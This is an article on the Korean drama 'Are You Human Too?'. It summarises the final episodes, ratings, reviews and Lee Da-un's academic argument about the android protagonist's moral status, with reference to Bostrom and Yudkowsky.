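By episode 33 Nam Shin III has stopped hiding what he is. He tells a company meeting, and according to MyDramaList the audience leaves satisfied after hearing his plans for a development called M-City. Alone with So-bong, he says that he could stay himself because of her, and that he is glad to be her robot. He chooses to belong to her, and she has no switch or watch to enforce it, though the line is still odd after she told him in episode 16 that he was nobody's flunky. In episode 34 her father buys him seaweed soup, the traditional Korean birthday dish, and calls him his future son-in-law. Nam Shin III tells So-bong he loves her, and they kiss.

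### Eleven hours and twelve minutes

By then the heir has forced the chairman to sign over his shares, become chairman himself, and lost the company to Young-hoon, who had been working against him. In episode 34 he takes the kill switch and uses it.

Oh Ro-ra has already changed her mind. According to Dramabeans, she decided that both her sons must live after watching Nam Shin III offer to walk off the building, which she saw through manual control mode's video feed. She starts writing a program to stop the kill switch, but it isn't finished when Ye-na warns her that the heir has stolen the switch. She takes the unfinished program to Nam Shin III on a chip and installs it as the switch is taking effect. While he can't move, Seo Jong-gil drops construction equipment on them. She saves the android and dies in his arms.

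Seo then calls the police and blames Nam Shin III for killing her. To make the story more convincing, he leaks the video of the attack on So-bong in the lift. The heir was controlling the android's body at the time, but the public sees only a robot attacking a woman.

Nam Shin III can't cry for his mother. He keeps replaying her death and tells So-bong that he wants to cry like a person. She hugs him from behind and says she is doing it because his heart is crying.

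The chip has only delayed the kill switch. Nam Shin III has eleven hours and twelve minutes left, and will slowly lose power. David thinks he could save him by examining the chip. Nam Shin III insists on seeing the heir first, to give him a message from their mother, and hides the countdown from So-bong until only four hours remain. Then Young-hoon calls to say that Seo has kidnapped the heir and is demanding the chairman's shares.

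So-bong begs him to leave the rescue to Young-hoon and says she doesn't care if the heir dies. He answers, "It's my rule to help humans. Help me stick to that rule." He also says that he couldn't do anything when his mother died, and that he will keep remembering it if her son dies now.

In the episode 4 fire, he threw Young-hoon aside without recognising him. This time he remembers everyone, and he stops to explain himself and ask for So-bong's help, and she goes with him. He is following the same rule, but now he has a reason for it that comes from his own life.

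They find the heir just as Seo is about to shoot him. Nam Shin III knocks the gun away, and So-bong frees the heir. The android passes on a message from the heir's mother, Oh Ro-ra, that she was sorry for leaving him alone again. The heir tells the android not to blame himself for her death. Nam Shin III then frightens Seo by deliberately missing him with several shots, and by pulling the trigger at his head when he knows the gun is empty. He keeps to his rule against harming people, unless terrifying someone counts as harm.

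With two minutes left, Seo's men corner the android on a ledge above the sea. They can't tell whether he is the android or the real Nam Shin. The real Nam Shin, watching from nearby, moves to give himself up, but the android shakes his head. He throws his battery watch into the water, shows them his bare wrist and lets them think he is the heir. Seo shoots him where his heart would be, and keeps shooting until he falls into the sea. At PK Group, the android's servers shut down one by one.

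He dies doing the job Oh Ro-ra first sent him to Seoul to do, impersonating her son to keep him safe. He gives up very little by then, since the kill switch would have destroyed him within minutes. He made the greater sacrifice hours earlier, when he could have gone to David and lived but didn't.

### The repair and the tear

A year later, Seo is in prison and Young-hoon is chairman. The heir has used his money and influence to find Nam Shin III, and David has repaired him. The drama treats him as the same person. One viewer, commenting on The Fangirl Verdict, objects that he shouldn't remember So-bong, because the drama had shown that the kill switch wipes his hard drives. If the viewer is right, either someone kept a copy of him or David has built a new android with the old one's manner.

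He surprises So-bong on a beach, moments after the heir has fooled her by pretending to be him. He hugs her and says that the rule is to hug her when she cries. He tells her that he has lost most of his special abilities, so he is more like an ordinary human. She replies that this only brings him closer to her, and that she has come closer to him too, because her heart, like a robot's, won't change any more. They kiss, and as she holds him, he smiles and sheds a single tear.

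During the repair, David could have given him the ability to cry. That would explain the tears, but not why he cries at that moment. So-bong is facing away and can't see him crying, so he isn't doing it to comfort her or to prove anything to her.

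## Ratings, reviews and the argument about personhood

The drama's first two half-length episodes, shown on 4 June 2018, had national ratings of 5.2% and 5.9%, according to Nielsen Korea. Seoulbeats, an English-language site about Korean popular culture, reported that the drama came third in its time slot. According to Soompi's *Seo Kang Joon Shares His Hopes And Ratings Goal*, Seo Kang-joon said before the premiere that 8.5% was realistic, then, when prodded, raised this to 10.5% and finally 15.5%. Only one of the 36 episodes beat the lowest of these figures.

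Episode 8, on 12 June, drew 9.9%, the drama's highest rating up to then. According to Soompi's *'Are You Human Too?' Achieves Highest Viewership Ratings Yet*, MBC and SBS had cancelled their dramas that night because of the summit between North Korea and the United States, so KBS had the only drama on terrestrial television. Ratings fell to 5.5% and 5.0% for the next two episodes, on 18 June, although Kang So-bong's discovery on 12 June that Nam Shin III is a robot might have kept the new viewers watching.

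KBS started the broadcast late on 18 June because of South Korea's World Cup match against Sweden. It then replaced the drama with football on three nights and caught up by showing four episodes in a row on 3 July. The last of these, episode 16, in which So-bong tells the android to obey nobody, had the lowest rating of the run, 4.2%. If the broadcast began at the usual ten o'clock, it ended after midnight. It is hard to say how much the football affected the ratings, because the drama had opened at a similar level before the tournament began. The final episode reached 7.8%, and the average for the run was 5.5%.

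At the 2018 KBS Drama Awards, Seo won an excellence award for an actor in a mid-length drama. Kim Won-hae, who plays So-bong's father, and Kim Hyun-sook, who plays a reporter, won supporting awards, and Seo and Gong Seung-yeon won a best-couple award. KBS gives these prizes to its own programmes, so they are weak evidence of how the drama compared with those on other channels.

Online scores are higher than the ratings would suggest. On 2 June 2026 the drama had 8.2 out of 10 from 40,619 users on MyDramaList, and on 20 June it had 95 out of 100 from 6,623 votes on AsianWiki. The voters chose to watch the drama and to rate it, so neither score shows what Korean viewers in general thought. MyDramaList also ranks it 146th for popularity but only 1,588th by score. Amy, who wrote a widely read review there the day after the finale, complained that many people had marked the drama down because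 they couldn't accept a woman and a robot falling in love.

### What reviewers praised and faulted

Reviewers were most enthusiastic about Seo. Dramabeans admired how little he did to distinguish his two characters, mostly relaxing the area around his eyes and making his expression more open. The Fangirl Verdict, which gave the drama a B+, had wondered whether the dual role was easy to play because the heir is so unpleasant and the android so sweet. The reviewer dropped that doubt after immediately telling them apart in a fantasy sequence in episode 35, where both sit at a table, happy and smiling.

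The Fangirl Verdict also liked the fast pace and thought filming everything in advance had helped the writer keep the story coherent. It was less impressed by the plot's logic. In episode 6, So-bong becomes the heir's personal bodyguard largely because she begs for the job, and in episode 18 the driverless car gets from an upstairs display to the basement car park without explanation.

Both reviewers were disappointed by how little So-bong does in the second half. Dramabeans complained that So-bong, a trained fighter, ends up gazing at the android while men do the heroic things, and that Oh Ro-ra, supposedly a genius, does nothing but cry. Seo Ye-na does more than So-bong to save the heir. She leaves her phone recording under a sofa, catches her father discussing the murder and the kidnapping, and plays the recording to the police.

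The Dramabeans reviewer also thought the finale was rushed. She or he wanted Oh Ro-ra's death to come a week earlier, and wanted to see the heir reform, but most of that change happens off screen during a one-year jump. This is a serious gap because the question in the drama's title also applies to the people around the android, and the heir is the clearest case of a cruel man who becomes decent.

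A Seoulbeats reviewer, writing early in the run, saw the show as a standard melodrama about a rich family, with an android added to liven it up. The reviewer argued that a secret twin could have taken the heir's place in the first half without changing the plot, and complained that Jo Jung-joo never explains how Oh Ro-ra built a convincing android in the 1990s when nobody else could come close.

The twin objection works for the boardroom scenes but not for much else. A twin would have his own claim to the company, Oh Ro-ra couldn't install a kill switch in him, and nobody would wonder whether killing him was murder. The complaint about the missing background is harder to answer. Because Nam Shin III is the only machine of his kind, his society has no laws or settled opinions about androids, and whether he counts as a person depends almost entirely on how a few people who know him feel.

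### Lee's argument

The Korean press covered the drama's casting, filming and ratings, but full newspaper reviews are hard to find. Lee Da-un's 2018 article seems to be the only academic study devoted to the drama. Since 2020, scholars have mostly mentioned it in passing as an example of robots on Korean television.

Lee begins with the people around the android, who break the rules they gave him while he follows them. Even So-bong agrees to spy on him, reasoning that her life is ruined anyway and she may as well make money. When Ji Young-hoon tells Seo Jong-gil that he is an animal and not a person, Seo replies that he isn't an animal, he's a devil. Lee sees a contradiction in people who order the android to be truly human and then give up their own humanity to get what they want.

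Lee uses "humanity" in a moral sense, defining it in a footnote as treating oneself and others as beings with dignity and rejecting acts that damage people's bodies and minds. The word doesn't refer here to the body, feelings and consciousness that humans are born with, so a machine can be more human than a man in Lee's sense even if it feels nothing.

Lee concludes that if an AI became corrupt, humans would be at fault, as both its models and its users. On Lee's reading, the human world may already be the dystopia that people fear AI will create, and people should prepare for such machines by first recovering their own humanity.

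The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Lee accepts that the android was programmed with his good qualities and is reliable because he lacks the bodily needs and feelings that lead people to break their own rules.

Good behaviour doesn't determine who counts morally. The heir has a right not to be murdered, however badly he behaves, and a baby has the same right before it has done anything good. Lee also asks whether a destructive human or a warm, useful robot has more value. But a robot could be very useful to its owners without mattering for its own sake.

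The case for giving Nam Shin III equal status therefore has to depend on his mind, which Lee discusses in the second half of the article. The android learns about sadness, joy, friendship and love. He stops asking what kind of robot people need and starts asking how he should live. So-bong also changes. In episode 14 she insists that he isn't just an object, because he has a mind and understands human feelings, and in episode 15 she asks what is so great about being human.

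Lee sees So-bong as the sort of person the philosopher Rosi Braidotti hopes for, someone who can form real relationships with manufactured beings as well as born ones. Braidotti criticises the habit of ranking humans above everything else. Lee also notes that Jo could have removed the android at the end and paired So-bong with the human heir, but kept the android as the romantic hero. Lee concludes that if a machine looks human and learns how the human heart works, people can't dismiss it as a mere machine and should give it a status similar or equal to their own.

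This argument depends heavily on what "learns" means. The android may have learned how feelings work without having any. If he has acquired feelings of his own, he has a better claim to equal status, but he can now be jealous or afraid, like the people he is supposed to put to shame, and has lost what Lee said made him reliable.

### Does it matter how he came to exist?

Lee argues from the android's mind to his moral status using a principle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A being has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that people have reasons to treat it well for its own sake. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) proposes that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence.

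Most people already accept this about humans. They don't think a child matters less because the parents used in vitro fertilisation or selected the sperm and eggs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. Under a companion principle, if two minds work alike and have the same experiences, it makes no moral difference that one runs on silicon and the other on carbon.

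The principle is a good answer to the heir's insistence that Nam Shin III is only a stand-in, because the purpose he was made for couldn't by itself lower his moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that origins can affect what particular people owe to a being. Parents have special duties to their child, and the creators of an artificial mind with moral status might have special duties to it. If Nam Shin III has that status, Oh Ro-ra owed him more than a stranger would have, which makes the kill switch worse.

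Lee uses the principle to support giving AI the same status as humans. But it applies only to an AI that has the same functionality and experience as a human, and the drama doesn't establish that Nam Shin III does.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish *sapience*, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons, from *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. In their view, an AI with sentience and the sapience of a normal adult would have full moral status. Nam Shin III clearly has sapience. He revises his hugging rule when he learns that some people don't want comfort, and he gives the heir a reasoned answer about who may command him.

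His sentience is much less certain. The Fangirl Verdict points out that as a robot he doesn't feel pain. He says he can't be sad, and his wish to weep and his final tear don't prove otherwise. He doesn't strictly have human functionality either, since he can hack computer systems and does his thinking on a company's servers. Those differences probably matter less, because few people think strength or computing skill determines how much someone counts. If he fails the condition, Lee needs another argument for equality, but it doesn't follow that the android has a lower status.

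Lee uses a test for personhood from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that once a machine can talk about its own experiences so well that nobody can distinguish it from a person, people should accept it as a conscious person. Nam Shin III is an awkward case for this test because he mostly tells people that he has no feelings, which counts against his being conscious if his word is good evidence.

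Some viewers trust the android's expressions more than what he says. The Fangirl Verdict's reviewer believes he develops feelings, and cites his smile at So-bong and his flickering gaze as part of the evidence. In a human, these would be good evidence of feelings. But as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe, other humans have brains much like our own, while an artificial mind might behave like a person and work quite differently. The android is also played by Seo Kang-joon, who does have feelings, so the more convincing his performance is, the harder it is for viewers to imagine that the android has none.

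Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a being could be sapient without being sentient, and what moral status such a being would have. Nam Shin III may be one. Lee has good reason to say that people shouldn't dismiss him as a mere machine, but calling him "equal" requires more evidence than Jo provides.

### A machine that stays good

Lee's main objection to the drama is that it naively assumes a reliably good AI. In a footnote, Lee adds that this assumption keeps the drama from offering a critical view of where technology is going.

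Cha Young-hoon told the news outlet MyDaily on 11 June 2018 that the android never goes beyond common sense, which he called the line an AI must not cross. Cha and Jo could keep the character within that limit by how they wrote and filmed it. Someone building a real android would have to work out what common sense requires, get the machine to follow it, and make sure it kept following it as it learned.

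Lee nevertheless defends the naivety, because a reliably good machine makes the failings of the people around it easier to see. This is a fair defence of the drama as satire, but it gives less support to Lee's larger claim that such fiction is a kind of simulator in which viewers can experience the future and prepare for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that people overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories because they have met them so often in fiction. They also think it a mistake to ask whether AIs will be good or evil, as if AIs were a single species, because the answer depends on how each AI is designed.

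Design also matters for Lee's claim about blame, because people could become as decent as Lee wants and still build a harmful machine by mistake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning system to assess mortgage applications and hides the applicants' race from it. The system still discriminates against black applicants, perhaps because their addresses indicate their race. The bank may still be responsible, but the discrimination didn't require anyone to misuse the system or set it a bad example.

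Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a reason why a good machine might stay good even if it could rewrite itself. Gandhi didn't want to kill people, so he wouldn't knowingly have taken a pill that made him want to, and a machine with good goals would similarly have reason to protect them. Nam Shin III isn't much like Gandhi, though, because he replaced his most important rule without knowing why, and by his own account he kept his good values only because of So-bong's company.

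### Whether he needs to become human

Lee describes Nam Shin III as growing steadily closer to a human, like a child becoming an adult. The Dramabeans reviewer expected that story too, and was glad the drama told a different one. In the reviewer's reading, nobody asked the android to be human, and So-bong and Young-hoon spend half the drama telling him that he is already what he should be, a robot with a good heart. The reviewer sees his behaviour and feelings as not human, and thinks he has no reason to be ashamed of that.

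The two readings overlap more than this suggests. Dramabeans also calls the android human "in all the best ways a person can be human", which is close to Lee's moral sense of the word. They differ over whether he has to resemble humans in other ways before people should value him. Lee's case for the android's status depends on his learning human feelings, which is an odd requirement after appealing to Braidotti, who rejects a common standard even for humans. Dramabeans could accept an android whose inner life was nothing like ours. But it values him for his kindness, and an android without that kindness would presumably have interests too.

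In a MyDramaList review, Amy says she thinks the android understands emotions but can never feel them, and that he loves So-bong all the same, because love is a value people live by and not a feeling. His conduct is good evidence of love in that sense, since he protects her and keeps choosing to return to her. It wouldn't show that anything matters to him the way pain matters to an animal.

The dialogue mostly supports Dramabeans's reading. So-bong tells the android in episode 16 that he is simply himself, and by episode 33 he no longer hides that he is a robot. The ending fits Lee's reading better. Dramabeans describes the couple as meeting in the middle, but the android, who has lost most of his powers and has a tear on his face, changes more than So-bong does.
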